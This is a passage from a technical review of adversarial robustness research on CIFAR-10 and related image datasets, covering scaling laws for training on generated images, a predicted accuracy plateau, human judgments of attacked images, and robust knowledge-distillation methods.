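Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with the number and quality of generated images, the length of training and the size of the network. Between 2021 and 2023, the record rose from about 66% to about 71%. The main change was a better image generator, while network size, training length and the number of images did not increase. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training data, and where the gains end. They trained a network to 73.71% robust accuracy, still the best reliable result. They also predict that robust accuracy from this kind of training will level off near 90%, however much computation is used.

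Both results rely on a scaling law, a formula fitted to many smaller training runs and used to predict the loss of larger ones. The basic form comes from a 2022 study of language models, and Bartoldson and colleagues added the quality of the training images to it.

### The training runs

The study comprised 238 training runs. Nearly all of them paired one of eight WideResNets, with between 6 and 316 million weights, with one of 29 sets of generated images. The sets came from these sources:

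| Generator | Sampling steps | FID | Images per set (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 5, 10, 30 |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 5, 10, 30 |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 5, 10, 30 |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |
| Discriminator guidance | 20 | 1.65 | 5, 10, 30, 70, 100 |

PFGM++ is closely related to diffusion models. Discriminator guidance corrects a diffusion model's denoising steps with a second network trained to tell real images from generated ones.

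Training followed the recipe of Wang and colleagues with two changes. The runs used no real images, and each network saw each generated image only once, apart from rare repeats. Training longer therefore meant using more images, so this study can't separate the effects of the two.

To save computing time, Bartoldson and colleagues measured accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack instead of AutoAttack. It gives figures about one point higher.

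### The formula

For a network with $N$ weights that trains on $D$ images, the formula for the loss on attacked test images is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-r}}{D^{q}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{s}$$

The fitted values are $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $p=0.24$, $q=0.23$, $r=0.28$ and $s=0.16$.

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to the limited number of images. Doubling $N$ or $D$ cuts the corresponding term by about 15%. The third term is a floor that increasing $N$ or $D$ can't lower, and it rises as the images get worse. Oddly, the second term is smaller for worse images, so a network trained on them needs fewer images to get close to its higher floor.

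For a network of 267 million weights (the size of the 2023 record holder) and 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561, so the floor makes up three quarters of the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues convert the loss $L$ to accuracy with the linear formula $1.2575-0.7496\,L$, which gives 70.7% here.

### How well it predicted other runs

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted five of the formula's seven values to the 40 runs with the best images, and the two exponents for quality to runs on EDM images made in 7, 10 and 20 steps. They then tested the formula on held-out runs with PFGM++ images and six-step EDM images, and report that it predicted the losses accurately. The PFGM++ test was easy, since those images have an FID of 1.76, which lies between two values used in the fit. The six-step images were a harder test because their FID is twice as high as the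 worst in the fit.

The formula fits poorly once the five-step images are included. For those, the researchers built a more complicated version in which poor quality limits how much extra images can help. They also left out runs that trained networks of under 100 million weights on more than 10 million good images, because some of these did worse than the formula allows. Including these runs hardly changed the fitted values.

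The record run of 2024 can be used to check the formula at a larger scale. It used about six times as much computation as the largest run in the main grid, with 366 million weights and 500 million images. For these numbers, the formula gives about 73.5%. The network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, which would be nearly 75% under the weaker PGD attack, so the formula was about a point too low. The record run also mixed in real images, which the formula doesn't cover and which may explain the difference.

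### Compute-optimal training

An ordinary training step costs about as much as three forward passes through the network, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 for an adversarial step, of which the ten-step attack takes 21 and the weight update 6. For their networks, the total number of operations comes to about

$$7{,}822\times N\times D$$

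With a fixed budget, a network twice as large can therefore be trained on only half as many images. The compute-optimal choice is the pair of $N$ and $D$ that gives the lowest predicted loss for the budget. According to the formula, the best $N$ grows as the budget to the power 0.49 and the best $D$ as the budget to the power 0.51, so extra computation should go about equally into both.

This balance depends on good images. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the exponents more directly, by taking the lowest loss any run reached at each level of computation. The exponents were 0.56 for the network and 0.43 for the data with PFGM++ images, and 0.73 and 0.27 with the poorer five-step EDM images. When the images are poor, it is therefore better to enlarge the network than to add more images.

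Bartoldson and colleagues concluded from every version of their analysis that the 2023 record network was too large for the number of operations used to train it. In the worked example above, doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.016, while doubling the network would lower it by only 0.010. They tested this by training a network of 79 million weights with the same number of operations, enough for about 340 million images instead of 100 million. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the record network, which is more than three times as large. In another run, they matched the 2023 record with 20% fewer operations.

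The better balance probably accounts for only part of that 0.9-point gain, about 0.4 points according to the formula. The smaller network also trained on images from better generators and on a larger number of distinct images.

Training computation isn't very sensitive to network size, since a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more to reach the same loss. The small network's larger benefit comes after training, when it classifies an image with less than a third of the computation.

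### The record, and a run without real images

The best network, a WRN-94-16, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It trained on 300 million different generated images, 100 million from each of the three best generators, and saw some of them twice. Training took about 500 million views in total, and one in eight was of a real image. The network therefore saw each of the 50,000 real images about 1,250 times, far more often than any earlier network in the table of views above.

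Another network trained only on the 300 million generated images and used each of them once. It reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy, more than the 2023 record. Robust overfitting in the usual sense is impossible in such a run, because no image is repeated. This network processed three times as many images as the 2023 record holder, so the result doesn't show that real images are useless. A fair test would repeat the run with one image in eight replaced by a real one.

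### The predicted plateau

The next table shows the robust accuracy the formula gives for the PGD attack when network size and amount of data are in the best proportion. The figures are calculated from the rounded published values.

| Training operations | Images with FID 1.65 (%) | Images with FID 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73 | 78 |
| 10²² | 76 | 81 |
| 10²³ | 78 | 83 |
| 10²⁵ | 80 | 86 |
| 10³⁰ | 83 | 89 |
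| unlimited | 84 | 90 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor, so each successive gain is smaller. The well-known 90% figure, in the last column, assumes an unlimited supply of images as good as real ones. With the best generator in the study, the limit is about 84%. At the scale of the 2024 record, perfect images would help as much as a hundredfold increase in computation.

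Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with perfect images. That is about 700 million times the computation of their record run, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. Taken literally, the formula implies training a network of roughly 3 trillion weights on 45 trillion images.

The forecast is too uncertain to take literally, because it extends the formula by nine orders of magnitude in computation and to an FID far lower than any generator in the study achieved. FID is also a doubtful guide at such low values, because it doesn't detect whether a generator is copying its training images.

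The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. The more complicated version has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48 for perfect images, which puts the limit at about 87%. The direct method, which follows the lowest losses observed, has no floor. For PFGM++ images and 10²⁵ operations, it gives a loss of 0.50, which is below the main formula's floor of 0.56 for those images. Runs of up to about 10²¹ operations are too small to show which is right. The slow rate of improvement is much better supported than the exact level at which it stops.

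### What people see in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a limit by testing whether people can classify the images that fool the network. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then classified the clean versions.

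On average, people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images, and their accuracy was about 25 points higher on the clean ones. GPT-4 correctly classified about 44% of the attacked images. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's plateau.

Some attacked images no longer show the original object. In one example, the attack turned a horse into what most people would call a dog, although it changed no colour value by more than 8 out of 255. Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The rest no longer showed any object clearly.

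This weakens the benchmark's underlying assumption that people don't notice changes of 8/255. The assumption is roughly true of attacks on ordinary networks, whose perturbations look like faint noise, but an attack on a very robust network has to change features that people also use to recognize objects. The finding is compatible with Yang and colleagues' measurement that photographs of different classes lie far apart, because a photograph of a horse can be altered to look like a dog without being close to any actual photograph of a dog.

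The study is too small to establish that the human limit is 90%. Its three human judges belonged to the team that proposed the limit, and they knew the dataset. They classified about 89% of the clean versions correctly, so they got around 300 wrong without any attack. Those mistakes account for about 3 of the 9.5 points by which they fell short of 100%. The count of invalid images comes to 7.3% of the test set, lower than the "roughly 10%" in the paper's summary.

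Other features of the design may overstate how well people do. The calculation assumes that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images that the network got right. The attack was also aimed at the network, and an attack aimed at people might fool them more often.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. On the remaining 9,273, their network scores 79.49%, and the estimated human score rises to 96.46%. But their network had misclassified all 727 removed images, so removing them could only raise its score. AutoAttack would perturb the images differently for another network, making a different set invalid. A fair benchmark would need an attack that can't change what a picture shows, and nobody has precisely defined such an attack.

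The problem may also affect training. In a preliminary check, the ten-step attack used in training turned the same horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the label was still "horse". Adversarial training would then teach the network a wrong answer, even though the original label was right.

LLNL, the US national laboratory where the four researchers work, offers some of the images as an online quiz. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with a larger group. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) mentions the plateau and the invalid images, but takes both findings from the 2024 paper.

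### The record since 2024

The network with 73.71% still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026. Every entry in the top ten trained on generated images or built on a network that did. The best entry that used extra web photographs instead ranked eleventh, with 66.56%.

One entry has a higher reported figure under AutoAttack, 75.28%. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took the record network after training and inserted, before each activation function, an operation that replaces any feature value close to its average with that average. They argue that such small variations carry little information about the image but are useful to an attacker.

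However, the operation is flat around the average, which masks the gradient. An attack that computes the gradient using a smooth substitute for the operation reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. The same thing happened with another network, whose accuracy was 71.07% without the operation and, with it, 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% under the adapted attack. RobustBench ranks entries by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, so neither modification counts as progress.

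The strongest newer results, the vision transformers with 71.31% in 2025 and 72.03% in 2026, don't reach 74% either. The 2026 model, from Huang and colleagues, has 95.13% clean accuracy, about 1.5 percentage points above the record network's. RobustBench listed neither transformer in April 2026, so its table is incomplete.

These transformers were trained on about 100 million images, a fifth as many as the record network. With the same images and number of epochs, the 2025 transformer was 0.6 points more robust than the 2023 WideResNet. A transformer trained on 500 million images might well pass 74%, but nobody seems to have published such a run, and a formula fitted only to WideResNets can't predict the result.

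### The whole cost

Bartoldson and colleagues counted the operations for training the classifier, but not for sampling the images or training the generators. Wang and colleagues had reported times for both sampling and classifier training, which makes a rough estimate possible.

At their rate, sampling 300 million images would take about 2,600 hours on a single A100 GPU. Training their WRN-70-16 took about 2,700 GPU-hours, and the record run of 2024 needed seven times as many operations, or about 18,000 GPU-hours on the same hardware. Sampling and training together come to around 21,000 GPU-hours, not counting the training of three generators. The whole study, including the search for the right settings, used over 10²² operations, about seven times as many as the record run.

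Huang and colleagues estimate that all their experiments, including evaluations and preliminary trials, took about 6,000 GPU-hours. For CIFAR-10, they reused Wang and colleagues' published images and an existing EDM diffusion model, so this figure doesn't include generating those images or training that model. By their timings, one 2,000-epoch CIFAR-10 run takes almost three days on four H100s.

The small 2024 network and the large 2023 network took equal computation to train, but that comparison leaves out the computation needed to generate the training images. The small network used 300 million different images and the large one 50 million. Sampling the additional 250 million would take about 2,200 A100-hours, nearly as long as training the classifier. The 20% saving also leaves out image generation. It amounts to about 540 GPU-hours, enough to sample about 60 million images, but even the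 smallest image set in these later runs had 100 million more images than the 2023 set, so generating the extra images would take more computation than was saved.

Images need to be generated only once if many networks train on the same set, as the published sets allow. For a single network, using each image several times may take less computing power than generating more. Wang and colleagues found that using an image three times did not hurt performance. If a scaling law included the computing power used to generate images, the optimum would probably be fewer images and a somewhat larger network.

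## Is this a form of distillation?

In distillation, one network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The method became popular in 2015 as a way to compress a large network into a small one. In the pseudo-label recipe, the standard classifier is the teacher, the robust classifier is the student, and the generated images are the transfer set, the data on which the student learns the teacher's outputs. A pseudo-label keeps only the most likely class from the teacher's output.

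The recipe distils the teacher's labels but not its behaviour around each image. The student has to keep the teacher's label under every perturbation within the budget, which the teacher fails to do.

### Soft labels and hard labels

Distillation usually keeps the teacher's probabilities for all classes, known as soft labels. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, give the usual loss, which in this notation is

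$$w\,t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^t(x)\,\big\|\,S^t(x)\big)+(1-w)\,L\big(S^t(x),y\big)$$

Here $T$ and $S$ are the class probabilities of the teacher and the student, and $w$ is the weight on the teacher's probabilities rather than the true label $y$. The superscript $t$ is the temperature. Both networks divide their logits (the raw class scores) by $t$ before turning them into probabilities, so a high temperature makes the probabilities more even and gives unlikely classes more influence. A high temperature also shrinks the gradient by a factor of roughly $t^2$, and the $t^2$ in front compensates for this.

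The pseudo-label loss on a clean image is

$$-\log S(x)_{\hat y},\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_k T(x)_k$$

This is the KL divergence between a label that puts all its probability on $\hat y$ and the student's prediction. The teacher's output approaches that label as its temperature goes to 0. Pseudo-labelling is therefore distillation with $w=1$, a teacher temperature of 0 and a student temperature of 1.

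Suppose the teacher's logits for a picture are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −2 for truck, and two students both give cat a probability of 0.80:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, t = 1 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Teacher, t = 4 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Pseudo-label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Student B | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The pseudo-label loss is 0.223 for both students because it depends only on the probability of cat. The distillation loss at $t=1$ is 0.029 for student A and 0.285 for student B, which gives truck a higher probability than dog. Soft labels also preserve more information when the teacher is wrong. If the teacher gives an odd-looking cat 0.50 for dog and 0.46 for cat, the pseudo-label is "dog", while the soft label keeps the 0.46 for cat.

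### Four combinations of teacher and student

Goldblum and colleagues combined distillation with adversarial training in a method they call adversarially robust distillation, or ARD. Its loss is

$$w\,t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^t(x)\,\big\|\,S^t(x+\delta)\big)+(1-w)\,L\big(S^t(x),y\big)$$

where δ is a perturbation that PGD finds by attacking the student. The teacher sees the clean image and the student sees the attacked one, exactly as in the recipe for generated images. ARD normally uses a robust teacher, but Goldblum and colleagues also tried standard teachers and students that trained without attacks. The table shows their results for a small network, MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-10. The teachers are ResNet-18s, and robust accuracy is under a 20-step PGD attack.

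| Teacher | Student attacked in training? | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Methods of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 93.53 | 0.0 | ordinary distillation, defensive distillation |
| Standard | yes | 84.18 | 44.61 | pseudo-labels in adversarial training |
| Robust | no | 76.86 | 38.21 | ordinary distillation from a robust network |
| Robust | yes | 79.47 | 50.22 | ARD |
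| None | yes | 80.50 | 46.90 | adversarial training with true labels |

As in the control experiment from 2019, the student of a standard teacher gets all of its robustness from the attacks in training. The student in the second row is 2.3 points less robust than the one trained on true labels, but 3.7 points more accurate on clean images. Its training is close to the third step of the recipe, but with soft labels and no generated images. The result is no reason to replace true labels with a standard classifier's predictions, but generated images have no true labels.

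The student's robustness depends on the teacher labeling only the clean image. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) reports that students of a standard teacher keep some robustness when the teacher labels the clean image, even if they train mostly on its labels, but lose it when the teacher labels the attacked image. When Goldblum and colleagues had the teacher label the attacked image in ARD, both clean and robust accuracy fell.

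Surprisingly, the student in the third row kept most of its teacher's 44.46% robust accuracy without ever seeing an attacked image. Training a student this way takes about an eighth as long as adversarial training because it doesn't require computing attacks.

The effect is fragile. When the teacher was an adversarially trained WRN-34-10 with 45.75% robust accuracy, the student reached only 5.46%. On CIFAR-100, the student of a similar teacher with 28.36% reached 1.30%. Giving the true labels 5% of the weight cut the MobileNetV2's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 9.65%. The student of the WRN-34-10 had 92.49% clean accuracy, eight points more than its teacher. A likely explanation is that a large teacher fits its training images so closely that its soft labels on them are nearly the true labels, so training a student on them without attacks is nearly the same as ordinary training.

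If this is a form of distillation, the student needs images that the teacher hasn't memorised. The MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy was 38.21% with the usual shifts and flips and 32.05% without them. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the difference to the shifts and flips letting the student see the teacher's behaviour at more points. Generated images would supply many more such points, but the DDPM images appeared only later.

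*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) also reports that ordinary distillation fails to preserve robustness. The paper instead trains the student to match both the teacher's outputs and its gradients with respect to the image, and proves that, under certain assumptions, the student is then at least as robust as the teacher.

### Defensive distillation

Before the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016 that distillation alone might make a network robust. In their method, defensive distillation, they trained a network on the true labels and then distilled it at a high temperature into a second network of the same architecture. They trained neither network on attacked images. The second network resisted one attack that changes only a few pixels.

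The resistance came from gradient masking. Suppose both networks divide their logits by $t=30$ in training but not at test time. The logits for cat and dog must then be 60 apart to give cat 0.88 and dog 0.12 in training. At test time, the same logits give dog a probability of about $10^{-26}$. The loss for a correct "cat" rounds to zero, and so does its gradient, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to follow. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner soon broke the defence with stronger attacks for three kinds of budget, including ℓ∞ and ℓ2. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled a standard ResNet-18 into another one at $t=30$, the student had 94.92% clean and 0% robust accuracy.

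### Robust soft labels

ARD still uses the true label to find the perturbation, and in its second term when $w$ is below 1. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed it altogether. Their method, RSLAD, takes every target from a robust teacher:

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\big\|\,S(x)\big)+w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\big\|\,S(x')\big)$$

The attacked image $x'$ maximises the second divergence, and the temperature is 1. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. The robust teacher, a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is for the best epoch.

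| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, best epoch (%) | Robust accuracy, last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.38 | 45.83 | 43.64 |
| TRADES | 81.93 | 49.23 | 49.27 |
| ARD | 83.93 | 49.19 | 48.90 |
| RSLAD | 83.38 | 51.49 | 51.32 |
| RSLAD loss, smoothed true labels | 85.67 | 47.88 | 43.92 |
| RSLAD loss, soft labels from a standard teacher | 85.02 | 42.87 | 42.08 |

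RSLAD is 2.3 points more robust than ARD, although about half a point of that comes from longer training. ARD is more accurate than TRADES on clean images here, but no more robust.

The last row seems to count against the recipe, even though Gowal's group gained six points with labels from a non-robust model. With the same loss, soft labels from a standard teacher gave 8.6 points less robust accuracy than soft labels from a robust teacher, and five points less than smoothed true labels. Zi and colleagues conclude that labels from non-robust models can significantly harm robust distillation.

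The two results are compatible because the experiments used the labels for different purposes. Zi and colleagues trained on the 50,000 real images, so their standard teacher replaced labels that were already right and added no images. In the recipe, the standard classifier labels a million images that would otherwise have none. The recipe also keeps only the most likely class, which discards the smaller probabilities. A standard network may assign a cat image a small probability of "frog" because of a faint texture that an attack could erase, and a student trained to match that probability must become sensitive to the texture. This may be a reason to use hard labels when the teacher isn't robust, but Zi and colleagues didn't run their comparison on hard pseudo-labels, so it remains a guess.

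A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. Zi and colleagues distilled six teachers of increasing size into a ResNet-18. The student's robustness increased with teacher size up to WRN-34-10 and then fell, although the larger teachers were more robust. A ResNet-18 teacher also produced a ResNet-18 student more robust than itself, so some of the benefit of distillation doesn't depend on a stronger teacher.

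Other methods adjust how much the student relies on the teacher. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), which relies only partly on the teacher when the teacher is unreliable, and MTARD, which uses one teacher for clean images and another for attacked ones. In Zi and colleagues' experiments, IAD reached 49.10% with the ResNet-18, about the same as ARD.

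### Networks that teach themselves

Zi and colleagues also point out that TRADES is itself a kind of distillation, in which the network is its own teacher. So when the recipe uses TRADES on generated images, the student learns from the standard classifier for the clean image and from itself for the attacked one.

Two methods from 2021 use additional networks. In *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening*, Tianlong Chen and colleagues first train networks with the student's architecture, then use their soft labels to smooth the targets in adversarial training. They also average the student's weights over training. In *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, Jiequan Cui and colleagues train the robust network to match its logits on attacked images to a standard network's logits on the clean ones. Of these methods, this is the most similar to the recipe, but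 it uses logits instead of pseudo-labels and real images instead of generated ones. A WRN-34-10 trained this way reached 62.99% clean and 31.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, argue against standard teachers for clean images. They found that robust networks are less confident than standard ones even on unattacked images, so a standard network's confident answers may be the wrong target. Their method, ADR, needs no separately trained teacher. It uses the averaged copy of the weights that many adversarial training runs keep anyway. If $P(x)$ is this copy's prediction, softened by a temperature, the training label is

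$$\lambda_x P(x)+(1-\lambda_x)\,y,\qquad \lambda_x=\lambda-\big(P(x)_{\text{top}}-P(x)_{y}\big)$$

where $y$ stands for the true label with all its probability on one class, $P(x)_{\text{top}}$ is the probability of the copy's favourite class, and $\lambda_x$ can't go below zero or above 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the copy gives a cat 0.3 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for truck. Then $\lambda_x$ is 0.6, and the label becomes 0.58 for cat, 0.36 for dog and 0.06 for truck. The correction ensures that the true class always comes out on top. During training λ rises and the temperature falls, so the copy's opinion counts for more as it improves.

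On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ADR raised robust accuracy from 48.81% to 50.38% at the best epoch and from 43.19% to 47.18% at the last. Much of its effect therefore comes from reducing robust overfitting. RSLAD hardly overfits, whereas robust accuracy falls four points by the last epoch when the same loss is used with smoothed true labels. Generated images also prevent robust overfitting, so it is unclear how much these methods add once a network trains on millions of these images.

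### What remains with generated images

Wu and colleagues combined ADR with a million DDPM-generated images on CIFAR-100. Their ResNet-18 had 27.36% robust accuracy with neither, 28.50% with ADR alone, and 29.59% with both. A nearly identical network from Rebuffi's group had also reached 28.50% with generated images alone, so the two gains roughly added up, although the comparison is imprecise because the two groups trained differently. With a WRN-34-10, adding generated images to ADR raised robust accuracy by 0.59 points but lowered clean accuracy from 62.21% to 59.60%.

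The gains shrink with more and better images, based on evidence from IKL, an improved KL loss that another group around Jiequan Cui published in 2024. They proved that training with the KL divergence is equivalent to training with the sum of a weighted squared error and cross-entropy with soft labels. When the teacher is fixed, as in distillation, the squared error contributes nothing to training. IKL changes the loss so that the squared error always contributes, and also uses information about each class as a whole to steady the targets for individual images.

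Replacing the KL term with IKL in the record 2023 recipe, with 20 million EDM images and a WRN-28-10, raised robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.75% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.44% to 92.16%. Without generated images, IKL reached 57.15% robust accuracy, about 1.9 points above plain adversarial training with the same network.

*Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor to IKL, adding a smoother weighting that makes training easier for classes to which the teacher gives high scores. The paper reports a new best result on RobustBench. This must be in a narrower category than the main ranking, because the 73.71% network from 2024 was still first there a year later.

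### Distilling the generator

All the teachers so far are classifiers. Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model itself as a second teacher. To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model has to compute internal features that describe what the picture shows, and the usual recipe discards them once the images exist. Huang and colleagues train the classifier to match these features, in a method they call diffusion representation alignment. The training loss is

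$$L_{\text{AT}}-\lambda\,\cos\Big(g\big(h(x+\delta)\big),\;h_{\text{diff}}\big(x+\text{noise},\,y\big)\Big)$$

$L_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, here TRADES, and $h$ gives the classifier's features. The frozen diffusion model computes the features $h_{\text{diff}}$ from the clean image with a little random noise added, given the class $y$. A small three-layer network $g$ translates between the two kinds of features. It is trained along with the classifier and is needed only during training. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction, and training pushes it towards 1, with a strength set by λ = 1.2. As in ARD, the teacher receives an unattacked image and the student an attacked one.

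On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model is the same EDM that generated the training images, so the method uses no additional data. Computing the EDM's features adds about 4% to the training time.

With 20 million generated images, alignment raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86% and its clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%. The next table compares the percentage-point changes from IKL and from alignment. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer.

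| Method | Generated images | Network | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKL | none | WRN-34-10 | +0.69 | +1.88 |
| IKL | 20 million | WRN-28-10 | −0.28 | +0.44 |
| Alignment | none | WRN-34-10 | +4.56 | +2.44 |
| Alignment | 1 million | WRN-28-10 | +1.20 | +0.74 |
| Alignment | 20 million | WRN-28-10 | +0.73 | +0.55 |
| Alignment | 20 million | ViT-B/2 | +1.05 | +1.27 |
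| Alignment | 50 million | ViT-B/2 | +0.78 | +0.72 |

Both methods help most without generated images, though some of these comparisons are between different groups' training runs. With 20 million generated images, the two methods improve the WideResNet's robust accuracy by about the same amount. They differ in clean accuracy, which alignment raises in every row.

For a given architecture, the gain from alignment shrinks as generated images become more plentiful, as one would expect if the images already pass on part of what the diffusion model has learned. Some gain remains, so the features seem to contain something that a classifier doesn't learn from 50 million samples, at least not in 2,000 epochs. The diffusion model saw only the CIFAR-10 training images, so this can't be outside information.

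### Is it the features or just the noise?

Huang and colleagues tested whether any network trained on noisy images would work as a teacher. They trained a classifier with the same encoder architecture as the diffusion model, on images with the same amount of noise. It was about as accurate as a simple classifier on top of the diffusion features. They then used its features as the target for a WRN-28-10 trained with a million generated images. Robust accuracy was 63.35% without alignment, 64.09% with alignment to the diffusion features, and 62.62% with alignment to the noise-trained classifier. Aligning to the classifier lowered robust accuracy, so training on noise doesn't explain the gain from the diffusion features. Huang and colleagues credit the generative objective. They also found that aligning to the classifier made the student more sensitive to fine detail in the image, whereas aligning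 to the diffusion features made it less sensitive overall.

A larger teacher is not automatically better either. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator trained on far more images, gave 63.60%. In tests on ImageNet, features from three general-purpose vision models (DINOv3, MAE and CLIP) made training collapse within a few epochs, even at a twelfth of the usual strength.

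The diffusion features are themselves only slightly robust. A simple classifier on top of the frozen features resists small perturbations better than a standard network, but it is much less robust than an adversarially trained network at 8/255. An earlier group reported 46.0% robust accuracy for a classifier on frozen diffusion features with random noise at test time, but Huang and colleagues measured 17.3% under an attack that accounts for the randomness.

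The diffusion model's encoder can also be trained adversarially to serve as the robust classifier. Without generated images, this gave 87.77% clean and 55.76% robust accuracy, compared with 89.18% and 57.71% for a WRN-34-10 with alignment. The encoder also took 35% longer to train per epoch.

### How many dimensions the classifier uses

Huang and colleagues studied how the two uses of the diffusion model affect a classifier by counting how many dimensions of its feature space it needs. They found the principal components of the features, the directions in which the features vary most, and kept only the first $K$ before the final layer. The first number in the table is the smallest $K$ that preserves 99% of the network's clean accuracy, and the second is the $K$ at which robust accuracy is highest. All four networks are WRN-28-10s trained on CIFAR-10.

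| Training | Components for clean accuracy | Components for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 14 | 9 |
| Real images, with alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With generated images | 11 | 11 |
| With generated images and alignment | 15 | 23 |

Robust accuracy peaks and then falls as more components are added back, so attacks apparently work partly through directions that matter little for clean images.

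A linear layer can separate ten classes using nine directions, and the networks without alignment use hardly more than that. Generated images slightly reduce the number of directions needed for clean accuracy, while alignment increases it, especially when training uses only real images. Huang and colleagues conclude that the two play complementary roles, with generated images concentrating the necessary information in a few directions and alignment making the network use more directions for robust features.

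The measurement fits the finding that the two methods work well together, but it doesn't explain why either improves robustness. The methods move the first number in opposite directions, yet both make the network more robust, so neither a low nor a high number can be the cause by itself. The difference between 14 and 11 is also small, and the table doesn't show how much the numbers vary between training runs.

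A second analysis gave more consistent results. Huang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that try to rebuild a classifier's features from a small number of active components. The autoencoders rebuilt the features better for classifiers trained with generated images, and better still with alignment. They take this to mean that the features are less entangled, a property other researchers have linked to robustness.

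### Other uses of synthetic images in robust distillation

Robust distillation also uses synthetic images when the teacher's training data are no longer available. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* describes how a generator can produce substitutes for the missing images. DERD (2024), which *ProARD* (2025) cites as a related method, does robust distillation without the original data. This setting has the same parts as the pseudo-label recipe, except that the teacher is robust and the generated images replace the real ones instead of adding to them.

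A separate line of work distils the dataset instead of a network. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) compresses a training set into a much smaller synthetic one. The method records how a network's weights change during adversarial training, then optimises the synthetic images so that training on them follows a similar path. A network trained on these images without attacks becomes more robust than one trained on other distilled datasets. The robustness comes from the images themselves, unlike in the pseudo-label recipe.

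## Does it carry over to larger images, other attacks and proven guarantees?

Images from diffusion models have also raised robust accuracy on pictures of house numbers and on photographs of up to 224 by 224 pixels. For the larger photographs, though, much of the reported robustness depends on data from outside the training set.

### SVHN and TinyImageNet

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a WRN-28-10 trained only on real images has 56.83% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. A million DDPM images raised this to 60.90% in 2021. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 61.85% with a million EDM images, and 64.01% with 50 million and twice as many epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 92.87% with only real images to 95.56% with 50 million EDM images.

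The total gain on SVHN is 7.2 points, compared with 12.7 for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. Real photographs may help more than generated ones on SVHN. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues gained 10.7 points by adding 531,000 pseudo-labeled photographs of house numbers, though they used half the perturbation budget and a weaker attack.

TinyImageNet's 64-by-64-pixel images all come from the much larger ImageNet, so a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone can be compared with one trained on all of ImageNet. In the table, every classifier is a WRN-28-10, and each generated set has a million images.

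| Generator | Generator's training data | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 51.56 | 21.56 |
| EDM | TinyImageNet | 53.62 | 23.40 |
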